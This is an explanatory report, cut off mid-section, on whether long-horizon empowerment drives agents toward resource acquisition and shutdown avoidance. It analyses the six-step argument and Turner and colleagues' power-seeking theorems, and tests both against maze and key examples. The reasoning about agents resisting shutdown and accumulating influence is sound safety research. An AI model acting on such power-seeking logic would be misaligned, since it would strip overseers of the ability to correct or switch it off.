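# Does long-horizon empowerment lead an agent to acquire resources and resist shutdown?

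## What empowerment measures and what the argument claims

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a computer game. Researchers have built agents whose only objective is to reach situations where their empowerment is high. In small simulated worlds, the resulting behaviour looks harmless. An agent in a maze, for instance, heads for the cells from which it can reach the most other cells. According to one argument, an agent with the same objective does best by gathering resources, gaining influence and staying switched on if it looks far ahead, acts through broad skills rather than single movements, and lives in a world with a great deal to do.

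Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment*, their introduction to the field, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and probably without comparing how their lives could turn out with and without it. They rely on a shortcut, which Salge and colleagues call preparedness: other things being equal, it is better to have options. The same shortcut explains why people would rather be rich than poor, or free than imprisoned, whatever they are doing that day. Empowerment turns this shortcut into a quantity. An agent guided only by that quantity would own the corkscrew, and the argument is roughly about whether it would go on to acquire much more.

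### Counting outcomes in bits

An agent's options should be measured by counting the results it can produce and tell apart, not the actions open to it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv pointed out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) that an agent with a hundred actions has no control over anything if it perceives the same result after every one. If an agent can reliably put the world into either of two states that it can tell apart, it has two options, however many actions lead to those states. The count also needs some allowance for results that actions produce only part of the time. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, provides a way to calculate this.

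Take a panel with two buttons and a lamp. One button turns the lamp green and the other turns it red. Somebody in another room who sees only the lamp can work out which button the operator pressed. If the operator uses each button half the time, the lamp settles a question with two equally likely answers, and that is one bit. *Mutual information* is the general name for the quantity: how much an observer learns, on average, about one thing by seeing another. For actions $A$ and later observations $S'$ the formula is

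$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

where $H$ stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome. $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the lamp for someone who does not know which button the operator pressed. $H(S' \mid A)$ is whatever uncertainty remains for someone who does.

The figure can fall below one bit in two ways. If the operator presses green nine times in ten, the observer could guess most of the presses without the lamp, so the lamp conveys only about 0.47 bits. If bad wiring makes the lamp show the wrong colour one time in ten, even an operator who uses the buttons equally often conveys only about 0.53 bits. *Channel capacity* depends on the wiring but not on how the operator uses the buttons. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could achieve, and so the most information that the channel can carry reliably.

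Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, out through the world, and back to the agent's own senses:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's starting state, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S'$ is the agent's observation after the last action, and $p(a)$ assigns a probability to each possible sequence. The agent both chooses the actions and observes the result, so an effect it cannot sense adds nothing to its empowerment.

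In a deterministic world, where each sequence has exactly one result, the formula reduces to counting. Knowing the actions removes all doubt about the observation, so $H(S' \mid A)$ is zero and only $H(S')$ is left to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent could arrange that by picking one sequence for each outcome within reach and choosing evenly among those. With $N$ distinguishable outcomes within reach, then,

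$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N$$

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid. The agent can step in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position.

| Steps ($n$) | Action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

With two steps there are 25 sequences but only 13 destinations, because some sequences end in the same cell. Left-then-right ends where staying put twice does, and up-then-left ends where left-then-up does. For $n$ steps, empowerment is $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$ bits. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of outcomes always adds one bit, whether from ten to twenty or from a million to two million. All 13 cells count equally, because empowerment depends only on how many cells the agent can reach and tell apart,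 not on whether any of them is worth reaching.

### What an agent could do and what it does

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment, using the example of a well-trained hiker who can stand on a peak with trails leading off in every direction or set off down one of them. *Potential empowerment* is the control an agent could exert from a state if it chose its behaviour for that purpose. This is the capacity defined above, and in the example it is highest at the peak. *Effective empowerment* is the control that a particular set of behaviours actually exerts. If eight trails lead from the peak to eight different valleys, the potential empowerment there is three bits. A hiker who knows only three of the trails, and picks among them with equal probability, has an effective empowerment of about 1.58 bits. Effective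 empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so the control an agent exerts through its learned behaviour is a lower bound on the control it could exert.

Potential empowerment therefore depends on the state, the agent's range of actions and how the world responds, not on how the agent is behaving. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on agents that generate their own rewards, notes that an agent cannot strictly maximise its empowerment in a given state, because the definition has already taken the maximum. It can, however, move to states where empowerment is higher. Salge and colleagues add that such an agent only calculates how it could affect the world and does not carry that potential out. A pure maximiser of potential empowerment would thus move to the state with the highest empowerment it can reach and stay there. The argument about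 resources and shutdown concerns this kind of agent, which accumulates the ability to do things but has no reason of its own to do any of them.

The 2005 definition also assumes that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions before it starts, which engineers call open-loop control. This keeps the arithmetic simple, since each sequence can be treated as one large action, but it makes the measure inaccurate in any situation where the agent needs to watch and adjust. For example, a pedestrian can reliably cross a busy road by waiting for a gap and then walking, but not by following a list of steps fixed in advance. A measure that counts only fixed sequences would therefore rate the far side of the road as more or less out of reach.

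Ji and colleagues therefore replace the fixed sequences with *skills*: learned behaviours, each selected by a label, that react to what the agent observes as they run. The label, written $Z$, becomes the input to the channel:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi} I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's whole repertoire of skills and $S_+$ is the state at some later moment. Without the maximum, the same expression gives the effective empowerment of one repertoire. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected this sort of feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring far more computation, though they cited work by Philippe Capdepuy in which it did raise empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) prefer skills because they capture what a learning agent can actually do. A skill's label can also stand for anything from one step to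 the left to building a shelter or negotiating a lease, and the argument relies on this flexibility.

### Two horizons

How far ahead does an empowerment-driven agent look? There are two answers, and discussions often run them together.

The *empowerment horizon* is the $n$ in the formula: how many steps ahead the measure looks when it counts the outcomes an agent can bring about. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses actions to collect empowerment over time. The planning horizon enters through the objective that both 2026 papers give their agents:

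$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) + \gamma\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_1) + \gamma^{2}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_2) + \cdots\right]$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the agent's overall behaviour, which decides where it goes, not the repertoire of skills inside the measure. The agent visits the states $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on in turn. At every step it receives a reward equal to the potential empowerment of its current state, and the best behaviour maximises the expected total. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a bit of empowerment ten steps away counts for about a third of a bit now. The average look-ahead is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

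Either horizon can be long while the other is short. An agent with a one-step empowerment horizon and a $\gamma$ close to 1 will cross a large map to reach a spot with more immediate moves, but it places no value on a tool that takes three steps to use. With a hundred-step empowerment horizon and a $\gamma$ close to 0, an agent measures distant possibilities but always moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest empowerment, so it will never go through a narrow passage, where its options shrink for a while, to reach open country on the other side.

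An example from Belikov shows why a long planning horizon cannot make up for a short empowerment horizon. Some control exists only in combinations of actions, which a one-step measure does not capture. In the example, an agent chooses 0 or 1, sees a reading of 0 either way, and then chooses 0 or 1 again. The final reading is 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. If the agent makes its first choice at random and keeps no record of it, neither choice alone carries any information about the next reading, so the one-step quantities add up to zero over any number of steps. But the two choices together determine the final reading, so two-step empowerment is one bit.

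Both 2026 papers use the same $\gamma$ for both horizons. Instead of a fixed $n$, they use a random time for the later moment $S_+$, and $\gamma$ sets how far away it is on average. This is tidy mathematics, but it makes it easy to say "long horizon" without specifying which horizon is meant. A longer empowerment horizon also doesn't always make the measure more discriminating. In a small enough world, every state can eventually be reached from every other, so all states score the same.

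### Where the idea came from

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment in two papers in 2005. They objected that designers of adaptive systems had to write a new utility function, a score for how preferable each situation is, for every system and every task. They were also puzzled by how animals cope when a single mistake can kill them. Evolution corrects bad behaviour largely through death, and breeding populations are often small, so this feedback hardly seemed enough to explain it. They hypothesised that there is a utility function that is both local, meaning an individual can use it without a complete history or global knowledge of the world, and universal, meaning it applies to every species.

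In *Empowerment*, the companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv start from the sugar concentration around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is a good measure of how well its owner is doing but is useless for the other two. However, more sugar lets the bacterium survive longer and so reach more places where it might reproduce, higher status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them, for its own sake. Klyubin and colleagues took the common element to be the potential for control or influence, which they measured using channel capacity. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* advises that someone who does not know what to do should, as a rule of thumb, choose actions that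 lead to more status, power, money and control.

Acquisition was therefore part of the idea from the beginning, but as evidence rather than a prediction. Klyubin and colleagues saw that animals and people strive for resources and looked for a quantity that could explain this. Their calculations dealt with an open grid, a maze and the evolution of simple sensors and actuators, none of which involved money. In the argument about resources and shutdown, the premise is instead an agent built to maximise empowerment, and the conclusion is that it will strive for such things.

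### The argument in steps

Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* mainly proposes that safe AI should maximise the empowerment of humans, but it also says outright that agents optimising for their own empowerment seek wealth, social status, influence, power and immortality. Ji and colleagues, in the paper on scaling, list gathering resources, modifying the environment and surviving as behaviours long predicted in theory but rarely produced in experiments. They expect to see rich behaviour of this kind only in large, challenging worlds where it is difficult to stay alive and collect things. The combined argument has six steps.

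1. The agent chooses its behaviour to maximise the discounted sum of potential empowerment over the states it visits.
2. With a long empowerment horizon, the measure counts outcomes that take many steps to bring about. With a long planning horizon, the agent gives up some options now in return for more of them later.
3. When the inputs to the channel are skills and not single movements, what separates one state from another is which projects the agent could complete from it.
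4. In an open-ended environment, a world large and varied enough that an agent can keep finding new things to do and new means of doing them, many projects need materials, tools, money or other agents' cooperation. A state in which the agent commands these has more distinguishable outcomes within reach.
5. Shutdown removes both action and perception, so empowerment is zero for as long as it lasts, and the steps that the agent spends switched off add nothing to the sum.
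6. Therefore the behaviour that maximises the objective gathers resources, gains influence over others and avoids shutdown.

The corkscrew example shows how steps 2 to 4 depend on one another. In a house without wine, owning a corkscrew adds almost nothing to what a person could bring about in the next minute. Over the next week, it adds every outcome that begins with an open bottle, but only if the town has shops and the person knows how to go and buy wine. The conclusion in step 6 describes the optimal policy under the objective, which a given learning algorithm may or may not find.

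One objection is that the argument describes an ideal maximiser that nobody runs, because empowerment is computed locally in practice. An agent that looks five steps ahead has little opportunity to accumulate resources. Locality has been a design aim since 2005. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, count it as an advantage that a robot needs only a short-term model relating its current actions to the sensor readings that follow, not a full model of the world. Long horizons are also hard to compute. On the open grid, the number of action sequences rises from 3,125 at five steps to about 95 trillion at twenty.

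Even if an empowerment maximiser does gather control, critics can fairly question whether that reveals anything about agents with other objectives, because it is doing what its designers specified. Its objective rewards control itself, which gives it a *terminal control drive*. Much of the concern about AI and power is instead about *instrumental power-seeking*, in which an agent seeks power because it helps to reach some other goal. Cannell's essay traces that idea to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic AI drives. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a theoretical paper about an idealised learning agent, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) distinguish the same two sources of power-seeking and argue that both can operate. They imagine a choice between a region where many actions are possible and one where few are, with the same short-term reward in each. An agent that follows the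 reward alone might be indifferent, whereas one with a drive for empowerment goes where it has more control.

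## How a longer horizon changes which states the agent prefers

The argument assumes that a long horizon turns a mild preference for options into a drive to acquire resources. This assumption is easiest to test in a world with no tools, money or other agents, where the agent can only move around. Lengthening the empowerment horizon there first strengthens the agent's preferences among states and then eliminates them, while lengthening the planning horizon has no such effect.

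### From five steps to a hundred

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues used a 10-by-10 maze with internal walls. The agent has the same five actions as on the open grid, but it stays in place if it steps into a wall. Empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues compare maps of empowerment in this maze at several horizons.

With a horizon of one step, the agent's empowerment in a cell depends only on the walls right next to that cell. The agent can reach between one and five cells, so empowerment takes at most five different values across the map. The middle of a locked room three cells wide has the same empowerment as the middle of an open field.

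With a five-step horizon, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cell, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best one, where it can reach 46. On open ground it could reach 61. The agent now clearly prefers well-connected cells near the middle of the maze, and it leaves dead ends to reach them. Klyubin and colleagues found that a cell's five-step empowerment tends to be higher when its average distance to all the other cells is lower, so counting the cells within five steps gives a rough idea of how close a cell is to the rest of the maze.

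With a horizon of a hundred steps, the agent no longer prefers any cell over another. The maze is connected and has 100 cells, so the shortest route between any two takes at most 99 steps. The agent can therefore reach every cell from wherever it starts, and every cell has the same score of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64 bits, which is higher than the best score at five steps.

Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". All-knowing and all-powerful beings find no structure in the world worth caring about, because nothing is out of their reach. To take part meaningfully in the Trojan War, the gods had to act through human fighters, whose knowledge and power were limited. Likewise, an empowerment-driven agent can prefer one state to another only if there are limits on what it can do or sense.

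An agent that can sense too much has a flat empowerment map, just like one that can reach too much. If the maze agent could sense its position and also remember every action it had taken, all 3,125 sequences of five actions would lead to different observations, and every cell would score 11.61 bits, including dead ends. Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, or the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can tell apart, so the map is flat if empowerment reaches one of these limits everywhere.

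In practice the map flattens well before the theoretical limit. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, computed maps of a small grid world at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was mostly uniform. They also trained agents to seek empowerment at various horizons, then retrained each one to reach a goal, repeating this for every possible goal cell. This first training helped the agents learn their goals from less experience, but it helped less when the horizon was very short, and performance also dropped when the horizon was too long. The best horizon depended on the environment.

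Their remedy is to add up empowerment over all horizons $k$, with less weight on the longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k} \lambda^{k}\, \mathcal{E}_k(s)$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, this remedy worked better than any single horizon tested, and the exact value of $\lambda$ hardly mattered. In a small closed world, once $k$ is large enough for every cell to reach every other, the remaining terms are the same for all cells and drop out of any comparison between them. The remedy therefore restores the agent's preferences only through the short-horizon terms, which make nearby outcomes count again.

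### When every move is reversible

The maze is a closed world, meaning it has a fixed, finite set of states. In any closed world where the agent can get from any state to any other and wait there, all states have the same empowerment once the horizon is longer than the longest trip between them, so the agent no longer prefers some states to others.

A longer horizon alone gives an agent no reason to stock up on things that will always be available, which weakens the argument that long-horizon empowerment leads an agent to acquire resources. Suppose a shop twenty steps away sells corkscrews and takes returns. Having a corkscrew in the drawer may matter a good deal to an agent with a five-step horizon, because it can't reach the shop in that time. It hardly matters if the horizon is a hundred steps, because the agent can go to the shop and still do nearly everything it could have done with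 a corkscrew from the start.

Irreversible losses still lower empowerment at long horizons. Suppose that ten of the maze's 100 cells lie behind a door that lets the agent in but not out. The agent can reach all 100 cells from any of the other 90, so each of those 90 scores 6.64 bits at a hundred steps. Each of the ten cells behind the door scores $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The agent will therefore avoid the door but have no other preference about where it is. In general, if a move permanently cuts the number of reachable states from $N$ to $M$, a long-horizon agent loses $\log_2(N/M)$ bits. Permanent shutdown is the extreme case because it leaves only one state.

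The same reasoning applies to permanent gains. An agent that starts in a small region will take a one-way exit into a larger one. Possessions also matter again if the shop might sell out for good or a rival might take the last corkscrew, because delaying the purchase then risks a permanent loss. So a long horizon can lead an agent to acquire things, but only if the world contains something that the agent can miss or lose forever.

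### The doorway

An experiment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* includes a horizon between five and a hundred steps. Ji and colleagues built 8-by-8 grids in which walls divided the space into two halves joined by a narrow door. They calculated potential empowerment at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95, which put the agent's final observation about 2 and 20 steps away on average.

At 0.5, the shorter horizon, the location of the highest scores depended on the layout. They were at the door in one grid and in the middle of each half in another, where the agent had free space all around. At 0.95, the high scores were at the door wherever it was placed, so the agent preferred the spot from which it could quickly get into either half.

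A result in the same paper explains the attraction. Suppose the agent repeatedly tries to hit a particular target cell, with each attempt starting from the same point and lasting a random time. It needs a certain number of attempts on average if it picks a skill at random each time, and a different number if it always uses a given skill. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the logarithm of the first average divided by the second, averaged over skills and the cells they lead to, for the best possible repertoire. From the mountain peak with eight reliable trails to eight valleys, random choice takes eight attempts on average to hit a given valley and the right trail takes one, so empowerment is $\log_2 8$, or three bits. A doorway scores well because committing to "left" or "right" there makes a large difference to where the agent soon ends up.

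The door would no longer stand out if the horizon grew much longer. Crossing an open 8-by-8 grid from corner to corner takes 14 steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the final observation comes after at least 14 steps only 49% of the time, so the agent is often still on its way and its starting point matters. At 0.999, the figure is 98.6%. The agent could then reach almost any destination before the observation, wherever it started, so the scores would become more similar, as they do in the maze.

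The agent thus prefers chokepoints only when its horizon is roughly as long as the world is wide. Standing in a doorway gave it quick access to both sides and nothing more. There was nobody else in these grids, so holding the only door between two rooms gave the agent no power over others who wanted to pass.

### Do far-sighted agents converge on power?

Jacob Cannell takes a very different view of long horizons. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, extending the planning horizon in a complex, realistic environment makes the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals collapse onto a "convergent golden path", and empowerment directly estimates that path. Someone who wants to cure diseases and someone who wants to build cathedrals would both start by gathering knowledge, money and influence. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell puts the idea in a formula, given here with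 this report's symbol for the discount factor:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} V(w_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is how much the agent values that state, $P$ is a general measure of the agent's power in it, and $f$ is the planner that turns a total into a plan. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, planning for power and planning for the agent's actual values are supposed to give nearly the same plan.

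Cannell accepts that the claim covers a wide class of goals but not all, and that it fails for an agent that wants to die. The claim also concerns only the long-term part of what someone wants. A person who spends a hundred dollars on a good dinner gives up some future options for immediate pleasure, which a pure empowerment maximiser would never do.

Two experiments show what happens at short horizons, though in both the AI was trying to increase someone else's options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques built an assistant that helps a "leader" agent through a grid world. With a long enough planning horizon, the assistant moved aside and let the leader walk down a narrow tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the way because the tunnel offered few options. *Assistance via Empowerment* tested a software co-pilot that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When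 the designers put too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, the co-pilot kept the craft hovering, since a craft on the ground has fewer places to go.

Cannell replies that the landing game is too short. If fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot had years of a mission still to come, landing safely would keep the most options open. This is a reasonable reply, but besides lengthening the horizon, it adds a resource that runs out, a permanent loss and a future with many things to do after landing. Much of the incentive to land comes from these additions. If the game lasted longer under the same rules, the co-pilot would have no new reason to land.

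The plain maze is a counterexample to the claim in its most general form. If one agent's goal is in the north-west corner and another's is in the south-east, each will head for its own corner. Raising $\gamma$ will not bring their paths together, because the maze contains nothing that both would benefit from collecting first. Convergence requires a world where agents can build up general-purpose means that help with many different goals. The claim therefore depends heavily on Cannell's restriction to complex, realistic environments.

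Empowerment may also not be the right measure of power to use in the formula. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with a finite number of states, empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent can do when it learns its goal later, provided that the goal is drawn from a distribution that favours no state in advance. But the state with higher empowerment is not always better for such an agent. In their example, an agent can reach either of two destinations reliably from one state, and any of three destinations less reliably from another. Empowerment is higher in the first state, but an agent awaiting a random goal would do better on average in the second.

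### What Turner and colleagues prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known mathematical results on far-sighted agents and power. Each agent in the paper follows the best possible policy for some reward function, which assigns a number to every state; it does not maximise empowerment. The paper examines what these policies have in common across many different reward functions.

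They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and write the formal version in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The calculation draws a reward function $R$ at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and finds $V^{*}_{R}$, the largest discounted total reward an agent could collect starting from state $s$. It then subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't control, and averages over many draws. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

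Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state gets that state's reward, so its POWER is the average, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With $N$ states to choose from, POWER approaches $N/(N+1)$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

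| States the agent can reach and stay in | Long-horizon empowerment | POWER as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.909 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.999 |

Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER soon levels off for this distribution of rewards, while empowerment grows by 3.32 bits with every tenfold increase in options. An agent that maximised POWER over these rewards would therefore gain little by going from a hundred options to a thousand, whereas one that maximised empowerment would gain as much as it did in going from one to ten.

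When moves are reversible, however, a longer horizon shrinks the differences between states under both measures. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. Opposite corners of an open 10-by-10 grid are 18 steps apart, so their POWER can differ by at most 0.18 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.018 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

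The main theorems are about what most reward functions have in common, where "most" is defined by comparing all the versions of a reward function that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative.

One theorem holds at every discount factor. Suppose an agent can turn left or right. If the possible futures after turning right contain a copy of those after turning left, then turning right tends to be optimal. The theorem requires an exact match between parts of the world, which is rare outside simple examples.

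The results for $\gamma = 1$ need much weaker assumptions. Such an agent maximizes only its average reward in the long run, so what matters is which states it ends up cycling through. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in parts of the world that offer more of these cycles. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost stays in one "game over" state forever, while a living player can settle into any of thousands of cycles. So for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score, the best policy does not run straight into a ghost. The same result applies to shutdown if the model treats it as a state the agent cannot leave.

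The agent tends to keep its options open only when later states count. At $\gamma = 0$, it takes whichever next state has the higher reward, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, turning left is as likely to be best as turning right.

These theorems compare numbers of reward functions and allow plenty of exceptions. They don't show that all far-sighted agents converge on one path, or that the route with more POWER is always best. In one of the paper's counterexamples, going north leaves three final states open, while going north-east leads more directly to two of the same three. North has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards it is the better choice only a third of the time, when the extra state is the best of the three. Otherwise, an agent that knows its reward has no use for the extra state and does better by taking the more direct route.

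The theorems also do not cover resource gathering. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they present this as an extrapolation from what they proved. They also note that their results assume a finite world and perfectly optimal behaviour, and that AI designers do not choose reward functions at random.

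They also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon $n$, unrelated to the agent's own discount factor, and that this choice can greatly affect the result. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it does not converge as $n$ grows. The same happens in a hall with three side rooms if the agent has to walk through a door at every step. The hall's empowerment is 1.58 bits when $n$ is odd, because the agent can end up in any of the three rooms, and zero when $n$ is even, because it always ends up back in the hall.

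The other complaint is that $n$-step empowerment counts only final outcomes and ignores how freely the agent can combine them with what happens on the way. For example, two restaurants might offer the same three starters and three main courses. In one, each starter comes with its own main course, and in the other, diners can choose any combination. Both have three possible outcomes after the first course and three after the second, so empowerment is the same at either horizon, even though the first restaurant offers only three different meals and the second offers nine. Turner and colleagues concede that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories could fix such cases. The versions with a random observation time avoid choosing a fixed $n$, but they still record only one later state.

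### A short measure with a long plan

Cannell's formula concerns $\gamma$, but empowerment flattens out across the maze only when $n$ is large. With $n$ fixed at five steps, empowerment still varies across the maze however close $\gamma$ comes to 1, and a patient agent will still head for the position where it is highest.

It will even accept a temporary loss on the way. Suppose the agent is in a spot that scores 5 bits. Beyond a passage that takes four steps and scores only 3.5 bits lies a larger area that scores 5.5. Staying put earns 5 bits at every step. Leaving costs 1.5 bits per step for four steps and then earns an extra half bit at every step from then on. Adding up the discounted gains and losses, the trip is worthwhile when

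$$\gamma^{4} > \frac{1.5}{1.5 + 0.5} = 0.75$$

which means a $\gamma$ above about 0.93. At 0.9 the agent stays where it is, and at 0.95 it goes. Both agents use the same measure of empowerment and differ only in how much weight they give to later steps.

Planning can also make up for a short empowerment horizon. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push and perceive. Empowerment is higher near the box because the agent can push it to different places. If the agent is too far away to reach the box within its empowerment horizon, the box doesn't raise its empowerment at its current position. But if the agent plans far enough ahead and has learned that empowerment is higher near the box, it will walk there anyway.

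The method in *Scaling Empowered Agents* is divided this way. The agent tries out learned skills, which Ji and colleagues describe as "local probes", from the states it visits to estimate how much control it has there. A second policy takes these estimates as rewards and learns to reach the states where they are high. The two horizons need not use the same $\gamma$. *The Geometry of Empowerment* lists the two discount factors as separate settings for a 5-by-5 grid, though both are 0.95.

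A longer planning horizon can't always make up for a short empowerment horizon. An agent in the centre of a locked courtyard of 11 by 11 cells can reach 61 cells in five steps, exactly as many as on an endless plain, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits in both places. Even with a planning horizon of a million steps, it would collect 5.93 bits at every step either way, and would have no reason to leave if someone unlocked the gate. With an empowerment horizon of a hundred steps, the courtyard scores 6.92 bits and the plain 14.30, so the agent has good reason to leave. A long empowerment horizon thus has its strongest effect where the number of reachable outcomes keeps growing with the horizon, and grows faster from some states than from others.

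## When tools, wealth and influence raise empowerment

In a plain maze with nothing to pick up, an agent's empowerment depends only on its position. If the maze contains a tool, empowerment also depends on whether the agent holds it, because the tool lets the agent bring about outcomes that it could not otherwise reach, or could not reach in time.

### The agent that fetched a key

*The Geometry of Empowerment* includes an experiment with a simple tool, a key. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5-by-5 grid, the key is at the top, and parts of the grid are closed to an agent without it. The agent can move, stay put, pick up the key, or put it back where it found it. Ji and colleagues estimated potential empowerment for every state, including whether the agent was holding the key, and trained the agent to maximize it over time. Both discount factors were 0.99. The agent got no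 separate reward for taking the key, but it walked past the middle of the grid to get it, then returned to the middle and stayed there.

Suppose, for example, that the hallway has five cells and the closed areas contain the other 20. An agent without the key or the time to fetch it can reach five cells and has 2.32 bits of empowerment. With the key and enough time to walk around, it can reach all 25 cells and has 4.64 bits.

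Holding the key in advance has some value at a discount factor of 0.99 because the final observation comes at a random time. That time is about 100 steps away on average, but 5% of the time it comes before an agent at the starting point could have picked up the key. In those cases, an agent that already holds the key has more possible outcomes. This advantage is small at any one step, but after a short walk to get the key, the agent has it at every later step. With a long enough horizon, the advantage should disappear, because the agent can always put the key back, and all states should be equal when every move is reversible.

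The experiment supports the claim that a far-sighted agent will go out of its way to get a tool, but the test is easy. The key never wears out, no other agent competes for it, and there is nothing else to collect. In a survival game such as Crafter, by contrast, the player has to gather many materials while staying alive.

### Empowerment as a radius

Counting cells works when every action has a certain result. Ji and colleagues prove a theorem that also covers uncertain results. Each way of behaving gives the agent some probability of being in each state when the final observation comes. This amounts to a forecast that the agent can make true. Now imagine an observer who has to write down a single forecast without knowing how the agent will behave, and who wants the worst possible error to be as small as possible. That worst error is the agent's potential empowerment:

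$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \min_{q}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$\mathcal{P}(s)$ is the set of forecasts $p$ that the agent can make true from state $s$, and $q$ is the observer's forecast. The error $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log_2(p/q)$ over the results under $p$. For the hiker with eight reliable trails to eight valleys, the observer's best forecast gives each valley a probability of $1/8$. Whichever valley the hiker heads for, its true probability is $1$, eight times the observer's forecast, so the error is $\log_2 8$, or three bits.

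The set of forecasts is like a shape centred on the observer's forecast, with empowerment as its radius. Every skill in the best repertoire lies at exactly this distance from the centre, according to the theorem. The key opens the closed areas, which lets the agent make new forecasts true, such as being in a far corner for certain, and this pushes the edge of the shape outwards. Some possessions don't expand the shape. For example, a die that sends the agent to a random room it can already enter adds nothing, because a mixture of existing forecasts lies inside the shape.

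A resource can also raise empowerment by making existing outcomes more reliable. The paper's example compares two destinations that an agent can reach with certainty with three that it can reach less reliably. An attempt to reach one of the three succeeds 23 times in 30 and otherwise ends at one of the other two. The three destinations therefore give about 0.57 bits of empowerment, less than the one bit from the two certain destinations. A guide who made all three certain would raise their total to 1.58 bits without adding a destination. Much of what people buy works this way. A spare part, a lawyer or a reservation opens up few new outcomes but makes others much more reliable.

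### Actions such as "buy" and "hire"

The agent with the key moved one cell at a time. An agent that looks only a few actions ahead can still have a long time horizon if each action is a longer skill, such as "buy a corkscrew", which includes walking into town, finding a shop and paying. Looking three actions ahead covers three days if each action is a day-long errand, compared with three seconds if each is a one-second movement.

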